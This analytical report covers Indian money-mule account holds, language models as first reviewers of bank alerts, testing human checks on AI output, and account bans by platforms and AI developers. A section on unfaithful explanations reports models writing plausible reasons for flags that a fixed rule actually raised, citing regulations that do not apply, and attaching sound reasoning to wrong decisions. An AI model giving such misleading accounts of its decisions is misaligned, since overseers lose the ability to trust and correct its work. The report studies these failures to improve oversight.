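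His most basic objection is that the procedure is an administrative instruction without the force of a statute, and that banks still follow police requests that ignore it. Earlier experience supports him. In its *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) for Financial Institutions to LEA* (2024), the Central Economic Intelligence Bureau, a Finance Ministry agency, had already told police to review freezes periodically and asked them to avoid freezing the accounts of payment aggregators, which collect money for many merchants, because one freeze disrupts all of them. It also warned that sending the same request twice could put two holds on one account.

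In August 2026 the Supreme Court was still pressing the authorities to use the new complaint and refund modules. It was hearing a case about "digital arrest" scams, in which fraudsters pose as officials and frighten victims into paying. According to The Hitavada's *SC issues directions against cyber scams*, the judges said the existing measures needed "wider adoption, faster implementation, and continued follow-up". The court also told the Reserve Bank, India's central bank, to issue a procedure for suspected mule accounts.

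### The Reserve Bank's rules

The Reserve Bank's September draft defined a suspected mule transaction as one of ₹1,000 or more that a bank's monitoring software had flagged, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026). Banks would hold the disputed amount immediately and block a whole account only as a last resort. The customer would then have 20 days to account for the money, as Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) also reported.

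On 27 November 2026 the Reserve Bank adopted a revised version for six classes of bank. The rules take effect on 1 July 2027, though banks may apply them earlier. The table compares the draft, as described in the Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026), with the final rules, as described in webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026).

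| | September draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's time to explain | 20 days | 7 days |
| Bank's time to decide | 10 days | 7 days |
| Wait for an order from the authorities after the bank reports the case | 30 days | 30 days |
| Longest hold without such an order | 60 days | about 45 days |
| Takes effect | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

Gupta says the final rules shorten every phase, but the wait after the bank reports the case was already 30 days in the draft. Cutting the time to explain from 20 days to 7 also helps customers less than it seems to. The 20 days were a maximum, so a customer who answers on the first day gains at most three days, from the bank's shorter deadline. A customer who is travelling or needs papers from a supplier has 13 fewer days to respond, and if she misses the deadline the bank must report her to the police.

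The notice requirement is a much clearer improvement. By the end of the next working day, the bank must tell the customer why it has blocked the money, how to get it released and which officer to contact. British banks usually say far less because of the tipping-off rule. Indian banks must also keep records of their holds, with reasons, for five years, which would make it possible to count wrongful holds.

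The 30-day limit on holds has an exception. The bank must lift the hold on the 31st day only if it is satisfied with its enhanced checks on the customer. If it isn't, the rules as reported set no later deadline, so the customer may have to prove her innocence even though the police have shown no interest in the case.

A hold also needs approval at "an appropriately higher level", and the Reserve Bank says banks should avoid the "mechanical application" of holds to whole accounts. This seems weaker than the draft's "last resort", though it does put a person into the process. How much that person can do will depend on the bank. Gupta points out that a small co-operative bank, unlike a large one, cannot run a fraud desk around the clock, and fears the rules could become a box-ticking exercise. If approval has to come before the hold, a bank with nobody on duty at night must either let the money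 go or approve holds without reviewing them.

The Cybercrime Coordination Centre and the Reserve Bank's innovation arm agreed in May 2026 to share entries from the suspect registry to strengthen tools such as MuleHunter AI, according to AMLEGALS's *Mule Accounts and Cyber Fraud*. If the registry includes traders who once received stolen money, these tools may flag them again because they were flagged before.

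The new rules are written for holds that a bank places on its own assessment. A hold that starts with a victim's complaint and a police request, like the one on the Kochi firm, will still depend mainly on the Home Ministry's procedure. People caught at layers 9 and 10 may therefore benefit less than customers whose own banks suspect them.

### What speed justifies

The argument for freezing first is good because stolen money can pass through several accounts in minutes and is very hard to recover once withdrawn as cash. If half the remaining stolen money moved out of reach every 30 minutes, a hold after five minutes would save 89% of the total, and one after two hours would save 6%. A hold placed after seven days' notice to the account holder would save practically nothing.

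But this only justifies acting before hearing from the customer. Once the bank has blocked the money, the fraud victim loses nothing if the bank explains the hold or a person checks it the same day. In the Kochi case, the bank blocked a specific sum, and the harm came afterwards, when nobody would explain the hold or review it for months.

Yadav's main problem was losing access to his whole account, not just the disputed ₹36,000. Software can hold that sum as quickly as it can block an account, so the need for speed does not explain the full freeze. The better argument for a full freeze is that a real mule account may contain other victims' money and will keep receiving more. A bank could address this by blocking the whole account for a day while someone checks whether it belongs to a working business, and then, if it does, holding only the disputed sum.

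How long a hold should last is harder to decide, because police need time to investigate and a deadline will sometimes release money to a thief. A deadline shifts the burden of police delay from the account holder to the victim. But only the police can prevent the delay, so a deadline that forces them to justify keeping the money is still the better rule. It will achieve little if they answer every case with a standard request to continue the hold.

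The burden of proof matters most to traders. The draft asked customers to explain a payment and document the source of the funds. A shopkeeper can produce an invoice and a delivery note, but he cannot show where his customer got the money. Banks and police should therefore ask whether he supplied goods or services of similar value without knowing about the fraud. If he did, returning the money to the victim would shift the loss to another innocent person, and a court should decide who bears it.

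Other countries handle scams differently. In Singapore, the police issue the orders that restrict an account, and those orders can be appealed. Gupta notes that they protect people being scammed, whereas India's holds target suspicious accounts, so the two are not direct alternatives. Britain has a scheme that reimburses some victims who are tricked into sending money. When such a scheme pays, the victim can recover the loss without the money being found in somebody else's account, which weakens the case for long holds on people far down the money trail.

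## Language models as first reviewers of alerts

The Reserve Bank of India wants a senior employee to approve each hold on a customer's money, but approval does little good if the employee doesn't review the case carefully. The same problem is growing at banks elsewhere, because some have begun to have a language model review alerts first and staff check the result.

### From ranking alerts to closing them

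Banks first used machine learning to rank alerts, so that analysts could start with the most suspicious. Research from before the spread of language models showed that such ranking could remove many false alerts while keeping most of the true ones, according to Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*

A language model can take over more of the job because it can read the file. Developers usually build it into an agent, a program in which the model chooses each step, such as looking up an account or searching the web, until it can recommend an outcome. For the café owner in Ohio, an agent might collect a year of her deposits, compare them with the turnover she declared, look up the Turkish firm and read the bank's policy on structuring. It would then close the alert or pass it to an investigator with a written reason. If the bank decided to report her, the agent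 could also draft the report.

FNBO, a bank based in Omaha, says that AI agents have halved the time its staff spend researching alerts, according to American Banker's *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (2026). This measures only speed, and an agent that overlooked half the evidence could save just as much time. To judge whether the agents work well, the bank would need to know how many of the alerts they helped to close should have stayed open, and how many innocent customers they helped to escalate.

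### How often the models are right

*Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports the most direct test so far, in which Bretton AI, a company that sells AI services to banks, ran 14 models on 79 first-level money laundering alerts. To pass a case, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate it and write an accurate record that the bank could defend. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 34%. In cases with ten or more counterparties, the average pass rate was 13%.

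All 14 models failed the same 24 cases, so even a bank that chose the best model for each alert would have passed no more than 70% of cases. For 11 of the models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions were errors of judgement rather than misread data. The models had often identified the warning signs but drawn the wrong conclusion.

The models matched human analysts' decisions 65% of the time, which is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of cases. If the analysts had escalated 35% of the alerts, a program that closed everything would also have matched them 65% of the time. The analysts may also have been wrong in some cases, and Bretton gains if general-purpose models look inadequate without extra help. Still, the pass rates are so low that an unsupervised agent would look unsafe unless these problems had distorted the results a great deal.

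Giving the model better evidence helps. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) measured this on synthetic alerts. A model working alone had an F1 score of 0.41 on escalations. F1 combines the share of suspicious alerts that a system escalates with the share of its escalations that are right. The score rose to 0.62 when the researchers supplied relevant extracts from the customer's file and the bank's policies, and tested whether changing a key fact also changed the recommendation. A system with a score of 0.62 might escalate 62% of the suspicious alerts and be wrong in 38% of its escalations. Real launderers are probably harder to catch than synthetic ones, which follow patterns that programmers wrote.

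Reviewing sanctions alerts is a narrower task, and models do much better at it. Huyut, who works at the Turkish bank Kuveyt Türk, used the British and EU sanctions lists to create 12,200 invented customers. 1,200 were listed people under various spellings of their names, and the rest were innocent, including many namesakes of listed people. Fuzzy matching raised the alerts. Three models that a bank can run on its own computers then applied a written policy that let them dismiss an alert only on clear evidence that the name or birth date was different. A small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month, did not count.

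The table compares them with a simple rule that clears a customer only if the birth dates conflict, and leaves out 21 listed customers to whom Huyut had mistakenly given the wrong birth dates.

| First reviewer | Listed people wrongly cleared, out of 1,097 | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 7.0 |
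| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 0.6 |

The rule misses nobody because comparing dates is simple arithmetic, but it cannot determine whether two similar surnames are the same name. The models can, so Gemma cleared nearly all the innocent customers whom the rule escalated. Huyut therefore suggests using a rule to compare the dates and a model to compare the names, though he did not test the combination.

The mistake with the birth dates nearly produced the opposite conclusion. Huyut had preregistered a safety test that a model would pass if its miss rate was within two percentage points of the rule's. All three models passed at first, because the rule had correctly cleared the 21 customers with wrong dates and these counted as misses. Once he removed those customers, none of the models passed. If a bank had five listed people among its customers, a model that missed about 2% of listed people would have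 about a one in ten chance of clearing at least one of them.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off on real records. The researchers tested whether models could tell if two records from OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists and other public data, described the same person or company. The matching software OpenSanctions had been using wrongly matched 14.1% of the pairs, while OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly matched 0.9%. But the software missed true matches in only 0.4% of the pairs, against 0.7% for GPT-4o and 6.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. In both studies, models often treated a trivial difference in dates as proof that the records described different people.

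The models' errors therefore tend to favour the customer. Eight of the 14 models in Bretton's test also missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless activity. This spares innocent people but exposes the bank to fines. A bank could respond by instructing the model to escalate every uncertain case, which would automate the defensive reporting its staff already practise.

### Errors that follow the name

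Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. *MortarBench* (2026) tests models that review bank statements for mortgage lenders. In one experiment, the researchers added deposits to a statement, each labelled only with a US payment type and the sender's name, and asked which could be of foreign origin. On average, seven models picked 15.7% of the deposits with English personal names and 74.0% of those with non-English ones.

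The word "could" allows for a guess, but the models had only the name to base it on. The effect was strongest for names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, at 92.4%. When the researchers wrote the same names in Latin letters, as most American bank records would, the figure fell to 52.9%. GPT-5.5 picked none of the personal names rewritten in Latin letters, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked all of them. The test used only ten names per language, and newer models have since replaced both models, so a bank would need to repeat the test on whatever model it uses.

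A foreign connection often raises a customer's risk in an alert review. An agent that made the same inference about the café owner's account would count a transfer from her brother in Cleveland against her if he had a Turkish name. This could widen the gap that the Dutch auditors found, even if the bank's written policy did not mention names.

When a model reviews transactions, the bank can replace the names with codes, since the pattern of payments usually matters more than the names. The bank can also run each alert through the model twice with different names, as in the test suggested for Dutch reviewers. This takes little more than computing time, and the bank can repeat it each time the model is updated.

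Sanctions screening has to use names, and in Huyut's test the largest errors occurred in name matching, before any model saw an alert. Fuzzy matching found every listed person whose name appeared exactly as on the list, but only 69% of those with a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A second method, which represents names as numbers so that similar names lie close together, raised this to 74%. Fuzzy matching alone missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people, more than three times as many as any model later cleared by mistake. A first reviewer can't correct these misses because they produce no alert.

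### When the written reason is not the real one

A paragraph of reasons helps a supervisor only if it describes what caused the decision, even if it looks easier to supervise than a bare score. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a system of agents that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. One agent gathers evidence and another finds relevant regulations. A language model then gives a verdict, and a checker tests whether the cited regulations support it. Separately, a fixed rule can flag a transaction based on the risk scores of the Bitcoin wallets involved.

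The researchers reran the system with different combinations of parts switched off to see how much each contributed to the flags. The fixed rule accounted for about 94% of the flags. Most of the judge's own flags fell on lawful transactions, and the checker cancelled most of them. So the judge could write a fluent explanation for a flag that the rule had raised.

They also changed the risk score shown to the judge but not the other evidence, and the verdict followed the score. Stronger models decided correctly when the facts were explicit, but the Bitcoin data consisted of anonymous numbers. Hiding the score from the judge did not solve the problem, because the agent that gathered the evidence had already seen it. The judge also cited regulations that did not apply, and a simple citation check accepted them because it only looked for matching text.

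A smaller experiment on RiskTagger, a published system for grading suspicious Ethereum addresses, found something similar. When Chaughule and colleagues ran the same inputs again, the model's grade changed for 21 of 40 addresses, but the final label rarely changed because the code gave every level of suspicion the same label. The researchers used a smaller model than RiskTagger's developers did, which may explain the unstable grades but not how the code assigned labels.

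Huyut's test showed the opposite fault, a sound reason attached to a wrong decision. Qwen cleared 24 listed people, although its own assessments of 17 of them should have led to escalation. A reviewer reading the reasons would have found nothing wrong with them, but a short program that compares each assessment with the decision could catch all 17.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a design for finding money mules that reduces the first problem. A statistical model detects suspected mules, and a separate calculation estimates how much each fact contributed to the model's score. The language model may cite only those facts in its explanation, and an analyst makes the final decision. The researchers still warn that a well-written explanation may influence the analyst.

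### How well people check a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Its strength depends on who is checking the output. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias used experts working on realistic tasks. Among the nine, those that tested experts on their own kind of work found much weaker effects.

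*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer first, then saw an AI system's recommendation. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for the cadets.

Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Bank reviewers usually see the machine's answer first, so the West Point rates may be lower than a bank should expect. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out from scratch. A reason that links to the three deposits in question is therefore more useful to a reviewer than a page of general argument.

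Making every reviewer decide before seeing the model's answer would cancel most of the time saved. A bank could instead withhold the answer for a random one in 20 alerts, which would show how often independent reviewers disagree with the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Correction also takes extra work in most alert reviews, since approving a closure may take one click, while reopening the case means writing a reason and starting an investigation.

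Heavy workloads make this worse, though the closest experiment used an AI model as the reviewer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave the model drafts containing deliberate errors and limited how many figures it could look up. The model caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each level had only 25 faulty drafts, and people may behave differently, but they also need time to check records. If ten people had to check 20,000 closures in 20 working days, each would have less than five minutes per case. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bankers have begun to worry that bored reviewers will miss the mistakes of models that are usually right.

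### Why planted errors measure review and a sign-off rate does not

Suppose a model closes 20,000 alerts and 2% of the closures, or 400, are wrong. Staff review every closure and either approve it or reopen the alert. To test the reviewers, the bank takes 200 old cases that turned out to be serious, gives each a closing note like the model's, and mixes them into the queue. The reviewers reopen 60, or 30%. If they catch the same share of the model's real errors, they will reopen 120 of the 400 wrong closures and miss the other 280.

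Many banks could more easily report the sign-off rate, the share of the model's closures that reviewers approve. Assuming that reviewers never reopen a correct closure, the table shows why this rate is nearly useless.

| Model's wrong closures | Reviewers catch | Wrong closures that stand | Sign-off rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | none | 400 | 100% |
| 400 | 30% | 280 | 99.4% |
| 400 | 90% | 40 | 98.2% |
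| 120 | all | 0 | 99.4% |

The second and fourth rows have the same sign-off rate, although one bank has left 280 errors in place and the other has none. If *e* is the share of closures that are wrong and *c* is the share of those that reviewers catch, the sign-off rate is 1 − *ec*. The rate depends only on the product of the two, so a high rate can mean a good model or careless reviewers. The bank can measure *c* separately by planting errors, and then estimate *e*. Here reviewers reopened 0.6% of the model's closures and *c* is 30%, so the estimated error rate is 0.6% divided by 30%, or 2%.

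With 200 planted cases, the 30% is accurate to within about six percentage points. The number of wrong closures could be from about 330 to 510 if chance in the test is the only source of error. Planting more cases would narrow the range, but each one takes reviewers' time.

Even if correct, the 2% figure makes the model look better than it is, because most alerts are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of 25,000 alerts deserved a report, close to the 4% yield at large US banks. If the model closed 400 of those 1,000, it missed 40% of the cases that mattered. If review caught 30% of those mistakes, the share missed would fall to 28%.

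All this assumes that someone reviews the alerts the model closes. If staff review only the alerts it escalates, all 400 errors go uncorrected, much as Merrill Lynch left groups below its 20-point threshold unread. Huyut makes the same point about sanctions alerts and argues that banks should draw their review samples from the alerts a model clears.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewing systems on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A bank that planted only glaring cases would overrate its reviewers, so it should include files in which the important document is missing. The test in the example also raises the number of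 errors in the queue from 400 to 600, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual.

The same method can measure errors against innocent customers, which banks have less incentive to count. A bank could take cases it has already confirmed are innocent, such as the café owner's festival contract, and give them to reviewers with a recommendation to report the customer or close her account. If reviewers approved most of these recommendations, human review would be giving innocent customers little protection.

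Auditing more automated decisions can reduce the total number of cases people review, up to a point. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a scheme that lets software decide alone only where recent audits support it. On one set of payment data, auditing 5% of the automated decisions left people reviewing 27.0% of all cases. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation. At 30%, the share rose to 37.6% because of the audits themselves. The best audit rate will differ at each bank.

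### A second model as the checker

Some firms use another model for the first check and have people review only the disagreements. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes using this approach to merge duplicate records from different lists. One model judges whether two records describe the same person, and another looks for reasons to reject that judgment. In one case, the first model matched two records of a Chinese politician. The second flagged that one record placed him in the Ningxia delegation and the other in the Gansu delegation, and the case went to a person. The models have also struggled to recognise that a defence minister can later become prime minister. OpenSanctions gives examples but no error rates.

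A second model helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each missed 10% of errors independently, both would miss only 1%. Asking the same model twice helps much less than this. In the mortgage test, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the second version of a question wrongly 76% of the time if it had got the first wrong, and 7% of the time otherwise. Different systems share fewer mistakes. In Litvak's experiment, several systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. He did not count false alarms, which also add up when several systems look for faults.

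A second model from a different developer is probably a useful filter for a bank. It can't replace the test with planted errors, because the bank still needs to know what both models miss.

### What the law counts as human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under guidelines from EU data protection authorities, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

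In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the article to scores that someone else acts on. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. The same reasoning could well cover a software vendor's risk score that leads a bank to close an account, even if an employee signs the letter.

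Article 76 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, allows banks to make automated and AI-based decisions under certain conditions. Any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to increase or reduce checks on them, must be "subject to meaningful human intervention". The customer may ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, but these rights do not cover reports of suspicion.

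Closing an alert changes neither the customer's account nor the level of checks on her, so it may fall outside the requirement. Huyut treats this as an open question. If it does fall outside, a model could close all 20,000 alerts alone, but a person would have to consider its recommendation to drop the café owner. People would then review the decisions that could harm customers most, leaving the problem of missed launderers to the bank's supervisors, who have always cared about it.

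Banks will need evidence that human review is meaningful. A bank could log a click on every closure letter even if its reviewers never change an outcome. Planted cases in which the model wrongly recommends dropping a customer would give a supervisor better evidence. The right to an explanation is also difficult to satisfy, because a bank might forward the model's written reason for a decision that a fixed rule made. To give an honest explanation, the bank would have to record which part of the system raised the flag and what information that part used.

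The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22, and its bank regulators have left language models out of their main guidance on models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, covers statistical models, which would include those that rank alerts. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and withdraws a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The guidance is not binding, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the excluded tools still fall under general expectations for managing risk. The regulators said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. Until they go further, American banks have specific guidance on validating the model that ranks the café owner's alert near the top of the queue, but not on validating an agent that reads the alert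 and decides whether to escalate it.

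## Account bans by online platforms and AI developers

A person who loses a social media account in the European Union has some rights that a bank customer suspected of money laundering lacks. The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain their decisions and gives users two ways to appeal. AI developers also ban accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. Developers sometimes also have to decide whether to report a user to the police. This is similar to a bank deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report, but the law mostly leaves the decision to the developer.

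### What the Digital Services Act requires

Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' content must send a user a statement of reasons if it removes her post, makes it less visible or suspends her account. The statement must give the rule or law she broke and the facts behind the decision, and disclose whether software found the content or made the decision. The company does not have to send one to users who post deceptive commercial content in bulk.

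Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires all but small platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and software may not make them alone. The staffing requirement covers only complaints, so a platform can still let software make the initial decision to suspend an account. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will go further by requiring meaningful human intervention in a bank's decision to drop a customer. The DSA does not specify how closely staff must review a complaint, so a reviewer who approves whatever the software suggests might still satisfy it.

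Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The platform must deal with that body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

### How often appeals succeed

By early 2026, users had appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of platform decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law. The Commission's totals do not separate fully automated decisions from those involving a person.

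Outside bodies overturn a larger share of the decisions they review. Appeals Centre Europe is a certified body that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), from April 2025 to March 2026 it overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the cases in which it could see the content.

| What the dispute was about | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
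|---|---|---|
| Content the platform left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Content the platform removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Accounts the platform suspended | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | about 2,900 | 59% |

The 59% mostly reflects complaints that a platform did too little. More than 1,000 of the decisions about content left up came from disputes brought by three campaigning organisations, which probably picked clear violations. The relevant figures for people whom a platform has punished are 52% and 35%.

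People who have been wrongly punished are probably more likely to complain, as with complaints to the British ombudsman, so these reversal rates overstate the share of all the platforms' decisions that are wrong. The outside bodies' rates may overstate it further, since many of their cases are disputes that users cared enough about to pursue after the platform refused. A platform may also reverse a borderline decision that was defensible.

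Other effects work in the opposite direction. A platform judging complaints about itself can reject good ones, and software that helps answer a complaint may repeat its original mistake. The Appeals Centre avoids this because it is independent, but it applies the platform's own policies, so a user suspended under a badly drafted rule still loses. Similarly, the New Zealand ombudsman allowed a bank to drop an innocent customer because the bank's terms permitted it.

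The number of reversals is more informative than the rate, which depends on who complains. If platforms reverse only wrong decisions, they have made at least 50 million mistakes since the rules took effect. The true number must be higher, because many people never complain.

### Suspensions that nobody outside could check

The Appeals Centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and these quickly became its most common type of dispute. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000, of which over 5,000 fell within its remit. For each dispute within its remit, it asks the platform for the last post that led to the suspension. It received this material in fewer than 150 cases, or under 3%, and could decide only those on the merits.

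Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, although the user had supplied the agreed identifying details, and sometimes sent only the short description on the user's profile. The 35% reversal rate therefore comes from the few cases in which platforms cooperated, and chance alone could have moved it anywhere from about 27% to 43%. Platforms may also have found it easier to send the post when the violation was obvious, which would make 35% an underestimate.

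If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour by default. Users won 88% of its decisions, but 72% of all decisions were defaults, and the Centre overturned the platform on the merits in only 17%. A default decision doesn't show whether the suspension was right, and the platform can ignore it. The Centre doesn't receive consistent data on whether platforms act on its decisions. It made more than 1,000 decisions for the three campaigning organisations and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

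The process can work when a platform takes part. TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, but the Centre reviewed the post and found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok then carried out the Centre's decision to restore the post and remove the strike against the account.

Unlike the British ombudsman, the Centre cannot make a company hand over its file or comply with a decision. A British bank may have to reopen an account if it kept no record of why it closed it. A platform that withholds its records from the Centre may lose the case, but it can disregard the decision. The Commission, regulators, platforms and dispute bodies are discussing recommendations on how to share content.

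### How AI developers detect misuse and ban accounts

AI developers monitor what people ask their chatbots, which can reveal intentions far more directly than bank payments can. However, intent can still be unclear, since someone describing a murder may be planning one or writing a novel.

Anthropic monitors its users mainly with its own models. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes "classifiers", versions of Claude that each look for one kind of violation while the user is chatting. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with known images of child sexual abuse using hashes, short codes that identify files. The company may warn a user, suspend the account or close it. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated misuse, breaches of the company's terms and opening an account from a country it does not serve as reasons for a ban. Banned users can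 log in to fill out an appeal form and export their data.

OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, hashes and blocklists. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which covers violence, says that trained staff assess flagged conversations in context, including what the user wrote before and after. The company's general policy, *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), is weaker. Under it, staff "may" review flagged content, and OpenAI "may" tell users its reasons and "may" reassess a decision on appeal. People probably review most suspected threats and leave much of the routine misuse to software. The general policy also warns that OpenAI can act against users who misuse the complaints process, which might deter some people with good grounds for an appeal.

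The DSA makes some of these options mandatory for the parts of a chatbot service that it covers, but how much it covers is still uncertain. Anthropic reports that the act applies to only some features of Claude.ai. In April 2026 the Commission was assessing whether ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine, because it had passed the threshold of 45 million users, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). That status would add duties, including risk assessments and independent audits.

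### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it overturns. The figures run from the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The last two columns are calculated from these rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
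| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

From late 2025 to early 2026, appeals of Anthropic's account bans rose about as fast as the bans themselves, but the number of overturned bans rose 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain the increase in overturned bans on its transparency page. More of the bans may have been mistaken, or reviewers may have become more willing to reverse them. A single faulty rule could also have led to bans on many innocent users, whom Anthropic later reinstated together.

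The total averages about 63,000 bans a day. If each took five minutes to review, Anthropic would need more than 650 people working eight hours every day. Unless staff dealt with accounts in large batches, software must have made most of the decisions.

The number of wrong bans equals the number overturned divided by *a* × *c*, where *a* is the unknown share of wrongly banned users who appeal and *c* is the unknown share of those appeals that reviewers accept. If every wrongly banned user appealed and reviewers accepted all of those appeals, there were 42,000 wrong bans, or 0.4% of the total. If a quarter appealed and reviewers accepted half of those appeals, there were 336,000, or about 3%. If only 5% appealed and reviewers again accepted half, there were nearly 1.7 million, or 15%. Anthropic could estimate *c* by planting known wrong bans among the appeals, as a bank could do to test its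 alert reviewers. It could also estimate the error rate directly by having people examine a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed.

Even an accurate overall error rate could understate the rate for real people, because a ban of one person counts the same as a ban of one of 10,000 fake accounts run by a single spammer. Suppose that 10 million of the 11.4 million were fake accounts. The 42,000 overturned bans would then be 3% of the bans on real people, and the true error rate for them would be higher still.

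OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests for user data, but not of bans or appeals. The company also files EU figures, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that it classes warnings as suspensions and counts several actions on one piece of content separately. The suspension count therefore overstates how many people lost their accounts.

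### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself, the German broadcaster DW reported. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that software detected the activity in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered both a ban and a referral to the police. According to the letter, they found a violation of the usage policy but no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI then required for a referral. The conversations had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*,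 Edelson, a law firm campaigning on the case, cites reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police but company leaders decided against it.

This failure differed from U.S. Bank's, where alerts piled up unopened. People read the file, and their decision depended on the standard they had to apply. It is impossible to judge whether they applied it reasonably without seeing the conversations, and hindsight makes any warning look clearer than it was.

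OpenAI's ban of the Tumbler Ridge shooter had little effect because she had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI found that account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police. The federal police have confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). Banks that close a suspicious account have a similar problem.

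OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. O'Leary wrote that the company had already made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, means and time to be referred, and that it would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today. That is plausible, but it is an easy promise to make about someone already known to have killed. The letter gives no estimate of how many harmless users would also be referred under the new criteria. O'Leary also promised periodic checks on the thresholds of the detection software. These would resemble banks' below-threshold tests if staff also examined conversations that the software had not flagged.

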